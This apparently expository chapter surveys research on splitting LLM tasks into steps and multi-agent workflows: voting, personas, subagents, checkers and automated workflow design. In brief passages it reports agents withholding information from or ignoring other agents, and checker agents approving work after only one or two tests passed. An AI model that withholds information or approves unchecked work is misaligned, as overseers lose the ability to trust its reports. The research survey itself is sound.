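*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits a task about as far as possible. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

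In the new experiment, each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small non-reasoning model, covered a single move. The prompt contained the previous move, the current position and a general strategy. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which software passed to the next call.

For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw out answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model had become confused. If each answer is correct with probability p, the winner needs a lead of k votes and the task has s steps, the chance of finishing without an error is

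(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The formula assumes that votes are independent and, as the worst case, that all the wrong votes agree. At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a million moves without voting would almost certainly contain an error. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%. The system completed all the moves without a mistake.

Voting works well here because the steps are small. If each call had to produce a hundred moves, an answer would be correct only if all hundred were right, and the system would need far more samples to find a winner. Under the paper's assumptions, the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

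The run also showed why independence matters. More moves than chance would predict had wrong answers in both of their first two votes, though throwing out badly formatted answers reduced the number. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and proposed an illegal move. Two of these answers proposed the same move but gave different resulting positions, so the system counted them as separate answers. If the positions had matched, the wrong move would have been closer to winning the vote.

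In this experiment, Meyerson and colleagues, rather than a model, divided the task into steps. They made each move a separate step and included in every prompt a strategy that reduces the puzzle to two simple rules. They chose this strategy partly because models often suggest it themselves, but they say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. They also acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle.

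In a small additional test, the model itself divided the task. It repeatedly split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a way to combine their answers, and other model calls voted on the proposed splits. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but unlike multiplication, many tasks have no well-known way to split them.

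### Which tasks are worth splitting

In *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) studied a form of splitting in which the model handles each part without seeing the answers to the others, then merges the results. They argue that it helps when a task is too hard for the model to answer immediately, contains many subtasks that don't depend on one another, and is the kind of task where models tend to make mistakes along the way.

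In principle, this kind of splitting can't solve anything that a chain of thought can't, since a model could always write out all the parts in one long chain. Splitting helps because the model has less text to read while it works. Suppose a task has ten independent subtasks, each with a 200-token answer. In a single chain, the model has on average about 1,000 tokens of its own earlier output in its context as it writes. If it does the subtasks separately, the average is about 100. It then has less irrelevant text to distract it, and a mistake in one subtask can't mislead it in another.

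Multiplication meets both conditions. To work out 12 × 34, one can calculate 10 × 30, 10 × 4, 2 × 30 and 2 × 4 in any order, then add the results to get 408. With long numbers, splitting brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the right answer than any other prompt did. Addition fails the first condition because it is too easy, and splitting made no significant difference.

Fact-checking a long text also meets both conditions, since a model can check each sentence separately. In one example, a summary of a news article claimed that investigators had recovered a video of a plane's final moments, though the article said the prosecutor knew of no such video. A model missed the contradiction when it checked the whole summary at once, but found it when it checked the sentences one at a time. On a larger set of summaries, GPT-4 caught 58.7% of the false ones with chain-of-thought prompting and 70.0%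 when the task was split. Splitting also produced more false alarms, and the share of summaries it flagged that were actually false fell from 90.1% to 85.4%.

Zhang and colleagues list long division, conversations with several rounds of questions, and planning as poor candidates because each step depends on the ones before, though they did not test these three. Many real tasks combine independent and dependent parts. A model could search for flights and hotels in Lisbon at the same time, but the searches share a budget of €1,500. If each search has a limit of €1,000, both can find options within their limits that together exceed the budget.

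### What gets lost between the parts

Even when the parts are easy to separate, their meaning may depend on the rest of the task. In SCAN, "walk twice" always means the same two actions. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) found ordinary language harder when they tried to turn English questions into database queries in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. If a question is about the art director of a particular film, the query has to link a person to that film, but if it is about an art director whom two companies employed, the query only has to state the person's occupation. A model given only the words "art director" doesn't have enough information to write the right query.

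One method splits a task into subproblems that are complete sentences, each more complex than the last, and keeps the earlier answers in the prompt. It also chooses new examples to suit each question. It reached 95% accuracy on a test where the best earlier system scored below 91%.

However, giving each subtask more background means the model has to read more text, and shorter text was the main advantage of splitting the task. Someone also has to judge which details each subtask needs, as with the note about the wheelchair. This applies whether one model does all the subtasks or separate agents do them.

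The model can also make mistakes when it combines correct parts. In the last-letter task, GPT-3 rarely chose a wrong letter. Most of its errors came from dropping or repeating a letter when it joined the new one to the previous answer. For example, when it needed to add "w" to "dte", it answered "dte". In one of its few failures on SCAN, it translated both halves of a command correctly but put them in the wrong order because it treated "after" like "and".

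### When the first division is wrong

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had failed if a person divided them into the right subproblems, so the difficulty with those problems was mostly in finding the subproblems. Examples of good divisions didn't transfer well to other kinds of question. A prompt that showed how to divide maths problems was little help with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which has to be divided into when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented.

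Dividing a task wrongly is especially harmful because checking the individual steps may not reveal the mistake. Suppose the division is right 80% of the time, and the ten steps that follow have the check and retry described above. The whole workflow succeeds about 74% of the time, and even perfect steps could not raise that above 80%. If a plan for a trip to Lisbon omits checking the hotel entrance, the trip can fail even if every search returns a correct answer.

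Methods that divide the task as they go have some chance of recovering from a bad division. In decomposed prompting, the model receives each answer before it writes the next subtask, so an unexpected answer can change that subtask. In least-to-most prompting, the model writes the whole list of subtasks at the start, and no later step makes it revise the list. Developers can also have a model propose several divisions and vote on them, as Meyerson and colleagues did for multiplication, or search automatically for divisions that score well. Voting helps only if the model proposes the right division more often than any particular wrong one, and an unfamiliar task may have no answer key for checking this.

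## Does giving subtasks to different roles improve the result?

A single model can do the subtasks of a task in turn, but developers often give each subtask to an agent with its own role. Giving an agent a role can involve one or more separate measures. A developer could tell the hotel agent that it is an experienced concierge, start it with an empty context window, withhold the traveller's credit card number from it, or have another agent check its choice. The evidence for these four measures differs a lot.

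### Telling a model that it is an expert

The easiest way to give a model a role is to begin the prompt with a persona, such as "You are a lawyer". In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual multiple-choice questions, using several families of open models. No persona was significantly more accurate than using none, and some were less accurate. Choosing the best persona for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy considerably, but methods for predicting the best persona in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

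Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that personas make models worse at some tasks and better at others. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated that the probability of two dice totalling at least 3 is 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, the same model counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. But personas helped where tone, format or caution mattered. With a "Safety Monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of attacks on one safety test, up from 53.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may shift the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

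These were mostly small open models, and multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to the open-ended work people give agents. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and another model grade the answers out of five. Giving the model a well-matched expert role raised the average score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over all six measures barely changed. Roles helped slightly when the user wanted advice, for example about chest pain, and hurt when the user wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

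*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for workflows, and it used newer models. The study took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and ran each task with and without the role. One pair of prompts, which asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries, differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". With the phrase, the model added that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The persona evidently brought out knowledge the model already had.

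Gains in expert depth ranged from none in Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 7.7 points in GPT-5.4 and almost 20 in some of the Qwen models. However, all eight models got 17 to 30 percentage points worse at following exact instructions, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. A program checked whether they followed these instructions, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's taste. In a workflow, these failures could easily cancel out the benefit of extra depth, because the next agent may rely on the previous one following its prompt exactly.

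### A separate context window

The case for giving agents separate context windows is stronger. In 2025 Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent divides a question into parts and gives each part to a subagent, an agent that does one subtask, usually with its own context window. Each subagent searches independently and sends back a summary. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that accuracy is substantially higher than with a single agent because the subagents can explore more material.

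The company describes the main benefit as thoroughness, not speed. Its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and they often take longer overall even though the agents work in parallel. If it costs $1.60 for one agent to read hotel and airline pages for the Lisbon trip, a team might cost $4.80 to $16. UT Austin's course slides, *Parallel subagents*, give a higher figure of about 15 times, but that is relative to an ordinary chat, which uses far fewer tokens than an agent.

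A separate context window also helps when an agent has to read a lot of text to find a few details. Anthropic describes a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a fault. The order history may take up more than 2,000 tokens, but a subagent can read it and return only the 50 to 100 that matter. The programmer Simon Willison describes a similar use in software, where a subagent runs a long series of tests and reports only the failures.

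This works well if the developer knows in advance what the summary should contain, but badly if agents need the reasons behind each other's choices. In one Anthropic experiment, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic says each handoff in such a team loses information, as in a game of telephone. It recommends dividing work by the information each task needs, so that the agent that writes a feature also tests it. By the same reasoning, separate agents could research markets in Asia and Europe, because neither needs what the other has read.

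This is awkward for Drexler, whose open agency divides work by type, with different roles for planning, criticising and carrying out.

### When each agent knows only part of the story

Separate windows also create a risk that no agent sees all the relevant facts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had private facts that should have decided the vote for the better one.

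The researchers ran 400 episodes with each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups fail at such tasks in much the same way, by talking mostly about what everyone already knows.

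The experimenters arranged the facts to mislead the group, so this is close to a worst case. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the loss on 32 more neutral tasks, such as finding a path or satisfying a set of constraints. They chose tasks that one agent could usually solve alone, then gave two copies of the same model half the information each and let them exchange messages. They define the collaboration tax as

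tax = (score of one agent with all the information) − (score of two agents with half each)

A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair would lose 0.3. Of the 11 models, the weakest lost roughly half of their solo success. More capable models lost less, but even the best lost some. The loss was greatest on spatial tasks, where the two agents might describe the same place with different coordinates.

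In the failed conversations, agents were more likely to make up facts neither had, fail to ask questions, answer before combining their information, or accept an answer without reworking it. Adding an instruction to the prompt against each of these faults recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so the models could often have done better with the abilities they already had.

In both experiments, the researchers divided the facts among agents even though one agent could have held them all. The results are therefore a good reason not to divide the facts about a short trip to Lisbon among four agents when one could read them all. They don't count against using separate context windows for material that is too large for one agent to handle well.

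### Which tasks gain from a team

A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it uses more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this advantage by giving both the same tools and the same limit on total working rounds. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and software joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that also checks the agents' work. In a decentralised team, agents debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents exchange some messages directly. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

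| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all the tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but the effect varied considerably. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

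To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of stone into the crafting grid and makes the wall. The centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting. Only the crafting role was necessary, since looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents consumed a budget that the single agent used for the task.

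These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' argument that splitting suits subtasks that don't depend on one another. Kim and colleagues add that a team helps less when a single agent already does well. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when P is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the model predicts that more agents will make the result worse.

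The 45% threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be much higher or lower. The table also contains two exceptions: decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office work, where a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams did much worse on command-line work, where a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The full statistical model is a better guide to which arrangement to use. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations that the researchers had held back for testing.

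Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold with an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Kim and colleagues estimate that the failure rate itself was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### Assigning roles to a swarm

In Kim's experiments, teams differed mainly in who could talk to whom. Anthropic's researchers tested assigned roles more directly. They gave each swarm of agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository.

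Some swarms received only a general instruction to form teams and work together. In others, the prompt specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third set, one agent acted as chief executive and gave the others their assignments. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

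We shouldn't read too much into this, because if every swarm fails, the comparison may not reveal the benefit of a better organisation. The three-agent team that built a working video game for an Anthropic engineer included an evaluator with much the same job as the swarm's play testers, but the swarm's agents also had to combine the work of a much larger group.

Differences between models were easier to see. In swarms of 80, agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few were accepted into the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

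Larger swarms also had more trouble combining their work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a related pattern in teams that built applications, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

Agents sometimes specialise without being told to. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a forum where they could coordinate. The agents built their own tools and began to concentrate on particular kinds of flaw. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections of the code found 21 with 6.5 million. However, about half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside those assigned sections. Within the sections, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only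 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods would have found far more than the separate agents did alone.

### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) collects more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs from seven popular software frameworks and identifies 14 kinds of failure. Some come from the system's design, such as a poor description of the task or of an agent's role. Others arise between agents, for example when one withholds information or ignores what another has told it. The rest are failures of checking, where the system stops too early or accepts a wrong result.

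In *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier version of this work, Pan, Cemri and colleagues (2025) tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but these didn't solve the problem. They concluded that the failures needed more involved solutions, and doubted that better models would be enough. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they warn that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the structure is flawed.

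Later evidence supports this only in part. Sun and colleagues found that stronger models lose less when they have to share information, and Mythos 5 did far better than other models in the group decisions. But many of the same failures persist in newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examines agents that can consult a stronger model. On software tasks, the agent often ignored the advice if it hadn't decided for itself when to ask. Poor checking also remained common. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view in one case. In another, the last stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

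A team of agents can fail in ways a single agent can't, because one agent can ignore another or withhold information from it. The team can also still misread the task or accept a wrong answer, as a single agent can.

### Different tools and permissions

An agent with a long list of tools may choose the wrong one. Anthropic says this often becomes a problem at around 20 tools. It describes a system where a single agent had more than 40, spread across customer records, marketing and messaging. The agent confused similar operations on different platforms. Giving each platform its own agent fixed the errors, though the orchestrator then had to send each request to the right agent.

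Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead does more harm on tasks with many tools, which seems to contradict this. But they kept the tools the same across their arrangements, so they didn't test whether a shorter list for each agent would help. Developers can also shorten the list without adding agents by using Anthropic's search tool, which lets a model find other tools when it needs them. Anthropic says this can cut token use by up to 85% and improve the model's choices.

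Restricting an agent's permissions can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. An agent that can't make payments won't book the wrong hotel, even if it misunderstands the request. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, includes a subagent called Explore that can search and read code but not edit it.

### An independent check

Checking is the most promising use for a separate role, since a checker often needs to know very little. To test a program, an agent needs the requirements and the program, but not the history of how another agent wrote it, which may even make checking harder. Slides from a UT Austin course point out that the agent that made a change has a record of every compromise along the way, while a new agent sees only the evidence. Anthropic reports that verification subagents work consistently well across different kinds of tasks.

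Checkers still need precise instructions. The most common problem Anthropic had with them was that they approved work after only one or two tests had passed. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) adds that a checker whose only criterion is whether the output is good will approve it. For the Lisbon trip, "check that the entrance has no steps and the total is below €1,500" is a much better instruction than "check the plan".

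A fresh context window also doesn't make the checker's errors independent if both agents run the same model. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the game project, 18 of them gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two copies of a model may also misread a hotel page in the same way.

This matters a lot for the arithmetic of checking. In the earlier ten-step example, a check that caught 90% of errors raised the overall success rate from 60% to 93%. If the checker shares the worker's blind spots and catches only half the errors, each step succeeds with probability

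0.95 + (0.05 × 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.974

and all ten succeed about 77% of the time. This is still a large improvement over no check, but a test that a program can run, or a checker based on a different model, might catch errors that the same model would miss.

### Folding roles back into one agent

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many of its business customers to use fewer subagents. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis describes companies that did better after they moved the work of planners, request routers and subject specialists into one main agent. The main agent could load extra instructions, which Anthropic calls skills, when a task needed them. In comparisons across several companies, this design frequently beat both a team of subagents and a single agent with one very long prompt, and it was often cheaper and faster.

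One company used a dozen specialist subagents in a customer-facing service, which made it hard to keep a consistent style and left customers waiting longer for answers. Sarkis thinks companies often create a subagent for each department, so the software copies the organisation chart. She also describes a common over-built proposal, in which a classifier sorts requests, a fixed pipeline does the reasoning and an orchestrator sits on top. In these cases, she writes, one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would often cover most of what the agent has to do.

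She makes three exceptions. Subagents are still useful when a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up. They also suit tasks that can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that isn't needed afterwards. Finally, they can help when an agent struggles to choose the right tool or has conflicting instructions in its prompt.

This advice comes from a vendor's experience with its customers, and companies that ask for help may have unusually complicated designs. Anthropic earns money from tokens, so it has some reason not to recommend cheaper systems, but it also benefits when customers use its models for work their own software used to do. The advice fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when a single agent already does well. If models keep improving, a single agent should do well on more of today's tasks.

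A defender of roles could accept most of this. Sarkis herself says that subagents work well for checking, parallel work and separate permissions, and two of these matter for safety as well as quality. A benchmark that measures only completed tasks doesn't measure the benefit of preventing an agent from making a payment. If the main agent takes over the planner's role, it can still write a plan and wait for approval before it acts.

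For the Lisbon trip, this suggests fewer roles than the four in the original example. One agent could search for flights and hotels and keep track of the budget, with the note about the wheelchair always in its context. A second could check the proposed itinerary against the traveller's request. After the traveller approved the itinerary, a third could make the bookings, with access to the credit card and a spending limit of €1,500.

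## How do models come to design their own workflows?

In the three-agent example of the Lisbon trip, a person still decides the agents' roles, their order and what each one sees. Chain-of-thought prompting also began with people providing the structure. Wei and colleagues wrote worked examples, Kojima and colleagues replaced those with one sentence, and reinforcement learning later produced models that write out reasoning steps without being asked.

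Workflow design has moved in the same direction as chain-of-thought prompting, from human designs to instructions and then to training. It also went through a stage in which software tried dozens of designs and kept the ones that scored well. Chain-of-thought prompting mostly skipped this stage, although Kojima's comparison of 16 opening phrases was a small version of it.

A model that "designed" a workflow may have picked a few items from a list or written a whole program. So for each method, we need to know what the model can change, what people fix in advance, and what signal shows that a design is good.

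### From an instruction to a structure

In *Self-Discover*, Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) had a model choose how to approach a type of problem. They gave it about 40 short pieces of advice, such as "use critical thinking" and "break the problem into sub-problems", and then three prompts in a row. For the first prompt, the model looked at a few example problems, without answers, and selected the advice that seemed useful. For the second, it adapted the advice to the task, so that "break the problem into sub-problems" might become "calculate each arithmetic operation in order". For the third, it turned the result into a form with named blanks, after seeing a form that a person had written for a different task. The model usually did this once for each type of task and then filled in the form for every problem.

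One problem lists the drawing commands for a shape and asks what the shape is. Using the form, the model simplified the path and went through the commands. It found that the path ends where it began, so the outline is closed, and correctly identified a heptagon. With "Let's think step by step" or a plan-and-solve prompt, the model made a false claim early on and got the answer wrong.

This method doesn't test a form before the model uses it. But when the researchers checked the forms that PaLM 2 wrote for maths problems, they found that a human expert could reach the right answer by following 87.5% of them. Most of the model's failures came from calculation errors.

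Self-Discover produces a plan for one model in one context window, so the model never has to decide what another agent needs to know. In *Meta-Prompting*, Suzgun and Kalai (2024) had the model make that decision too. They told GPT-4 to lead a group of experts, all copies of GPT-4. To consult an expert, the lead copy writes its name, such as "Expert Mathematician", followed by instructions in triple quotation marks. Software sends those instructions to a fresh copy and adds the reply to the lead copy's context. This continues until the lead copy marks a final answer or runs out of rounds.

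Each expert receives only what the lead copy passes on, and the experts can't communicate with one another. A fresh copy may find a mistake that the lead copy missed. But if the lead copy leaves out the note about the wheelchair, no expert can recover it.

Like Kojima's sentence, the meta-prompting instruction is the same for every task, from chess problems to sonnets, but it is much longer. It suggests kinds of experts, and describes some as good at checking answers and one as able to run Python code. The model chooses the experts and what to tell them, and has only its own judgement to assess whether it has divided the task well.

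### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, added an outside score. Citing Sutton's bitter lesson, they argue that learned workflows will replace hand-designed ones. In their method, Meta Agent Search, one model writes programs that call another model. The process repeats these steps:

1. The designer model reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores. The archive normally starts with designs by people, such as chain-of-thought prompting and a debate between models.
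2. It describes an idea for a new design and writes it as a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. It then reviews its draft twice to check that the design is new and correct.
3. Software runs the design on validation questions, which have known answers. If the program produces errors, the designer gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. Software adds the design and its score to the archive.

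Each design is a program, so the model writing it can change almost anything, including the prompts, the number of model calls and the stopping conditions. People provide under 100 lines of helper code, choose the models that write and carry out the designs, and supply the validation questions. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the designs and the cheaper GPT-3.5 carried them out.

One search used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the system must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The third design produced several answers, refined them and combined the best, and many later designs built on it. The best design combined ideas for better feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12, and can take 41 model calls to solve a single puzzle. It writes five candidate programs and drops any that solve none of the puzzle's examples. It then collects comments from a simulated human reviewer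 and from "experts" on efficiency, readability and simplicity, revises each program three times, and writes a final program after comparing the best three.

The printed code for this design contains what looks like a serious mistake. A line meant to remove repetition from the comments splits them into individual words, deletes duplicates and joins the remaining words in no particular order. The model that revised the programs therefore received a jumble of words instead of advice. This was still the best design the search found. Its score measured only the final answers, so it did not show that the feedback step was broken.

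Searching for designs and testing them cost about $500 per run on ARC and $300 per run in each of the other subjects, mostly for running the designs. On ARC, Hu and colleagues tested 25 designs on 80 questions, five times each, for a total of 10,000 attempts at about 5 cents per attempt.

The search also worked when the archive started empty. Starting with human designs helped in reading, science and general knowledge, but in maths the empty archive led to a better design, which scored 67.5% compared with 53.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that starting from nothing led to more varied ideas. The maths result resembles the way worked examples lowered Mathstral's score, although the examples here are whole workflows.

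### Narrowing the search

As the archive grows, the designer has to read more and more history to work out which changes helped. AFlow organises that history as a tree. Each point on the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is a modified copy of the one before. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, start with a blank template and repeat a cycle for up to 20 rounds:

1. Software picks a workflow to modify. It favours high scores but sometimes picks a weaker workflow or goes back to the blank template, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
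2. A model sees which earlier changes to that workflow helped or hurt, along with examples of its output, and makes one change.
3. Software runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and records its average score.

In a search on GSM8K, the useful changes included adding standard operations in rounds 2 and 3 and rewriting prompts in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5, the model added a reviewer that altered answers without reasoning about them, and accuracy fell. In round 14, it added a step to rephrase each problem, but the new wording overemphasized discounts.

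In AFlow, the model may change the prompts and the code that connects the calls. People set the worker model, its output format and a menu of operations in advance. The operations include "ensemble", which combines several answers, and "test", which runs code. The menu speeds up the search but isn't essential. Without it, AFlow still produced something like an ensemble.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one AFlow search. Meta Agent Search cost much more, $300 to $500, though the tasks and models were different.

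A workflow that suits one worker model may not suit another. On a set of programming problems, a workflow that AFlow found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% when DeepSeek-V2.5 ran it but 90.8% when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with the workflow that AFlow found using GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting doesn't have this problem, because the same model writes the steps and uses them.

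AFlow searches over prompts and connections together. A design may do badly because its layout is wrong or because one agent has a poor prompt. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five agents with four possible prompts each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations for a single layout, but testing each agent's prompts separately takes only 20 trials.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, therefore tune the parts first. Their system, MASS, improves the prompts for each building block in its smallest version, such as a debate with two models that answer and one that debates. It then calculates how much the block helps:

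influence = accuracy with the block ÷ accuracy of a single agent

A block that raises accuracy from 60% to 66% has an influence of 1.1. MASS next tries combinations of blocks, including the influential ones more often, then retunes all the prompts in the best combination together. Dropping unhelpful blocks matters because only debate improved accuracy on HotpotQA, the multi-step Wikipedia questions.

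Models help write the prompts in MASS, but ordinary software chooses the layout. People fix the order of the blocks and the maximum number of agents. The search can leave out a debate or make it longer, but it can't put the debate before the summary. The search relies on validation questions, as Meta Agent Search and AFlow do.

### A new design for each problem

Someone planning a single trip to Lisbon has no set of similar trips with known best plans. In *MAS-ZERO*, Ke, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to design a workflow for each problem without such labelled answers.

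The designer model divides the problem into subtasks and assigns each subtask one or more of four building blocks: a chain of thought, a vote among several chains of thought, a debate, and an agent that revises its own work. The model writes the workflow as code, and software runs it. The model then reads the intermediate results to check whether each part of the workflow could solve its subtask and whether the subtasks together cover the original problem. An agent can also report that its subtask is too hard.

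If a subtask is too hard, the designer divides it further or gives it a stronger arrangement of blocks, and leaves the working parts alone. If the subtasks miss something, it revises the division. After several rounds, it picks one of the answers that the versions produced.

For the Lisbon trip, the designer might first split the planning into flights, hotels and budget. Answering the second question could then show that no agent is checking the hotel entrance for wheelchair access. But a model that overlooked the wheelchair when dividing the task could easily overlook it again when reviewing the division. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that a model may misjudge its own limits, and they expect better results from stronger checkers.

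They also kept the model from inventing new blocks, because early experiments suggested that too much freedom made it harder to improve a design from one round to the next. They report that off-the-shelf models struggle to design good multi-agent systems when just asked to. If so, getting a model to design a workflow takes much more support than getting it to reason step by step, which Kojima did by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

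### Several goals at once

A search that rewards only accuracy may return a workflow that makes 41 calls when three would do almost as well. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) searches for workflows that balance five goals: accuracy, cost, speed, consistency between runs, and robustness to noisy input. After the search, users can decide how much each goal matters.

MoFlow does this by keeping every workflow that no other workflow beats on all counts. Suppose three workflows differ only in accuracy and cost:

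| Workflow | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 cents |
| B | 85% | 2 cents |
| C | 84% | 5 cents |

B is both more accurate and cheaper than C, so there is no reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how the user weighs cost against accuracy. If a cent matters as much as one percentage point of accuracy, A scores 90 − 10 = 80 and B scores 85 − 2 = 83, so B wins. If a cent matters half as much, A wins by 85 to 84. MoFlow can serve both users with the same search.

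MoFlow also builds workflows differently from AFlow. It starts with an empty workflow, then one model role proposes small edits and another carries out the chosen edit. MoFlow can't score an unfinished workflow by running it, so a small neural network trained on earlier runs predicts how well the workflow will do. If the prediction is too uncertain, MoFlow completes the workflow in a few cheap ways and runs those versions. Another version of MoFlow learns only from past runs and doesn't execute any workflows during the search, which makes it at least 17 times cheaper.

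Even when a search scores workflows on several goals, someone still has to choose those goals. Hu and colleagues note that a search could also reward safety, but they rewarded only performance. MoFlow's five goals don't include how easily a person can understand the workflow, so a workflow can become harder to understand without lowering its score.

### Training a model to divide work

Most of the effort in search goes into trying out designs for a particular kind of task. Training instead uses that effort to improve the model that designs workflows, so that it can write one for each new request. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) names MAS-GPT and ScoreFlow as two early systems that use training.

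A clearer parallel with reasoning models comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor first writes a chain of thought and then a workflow of up to five steps. The workflow consists of three lists: the subtasks, the model that does each one, and the earlier results that each model may read.

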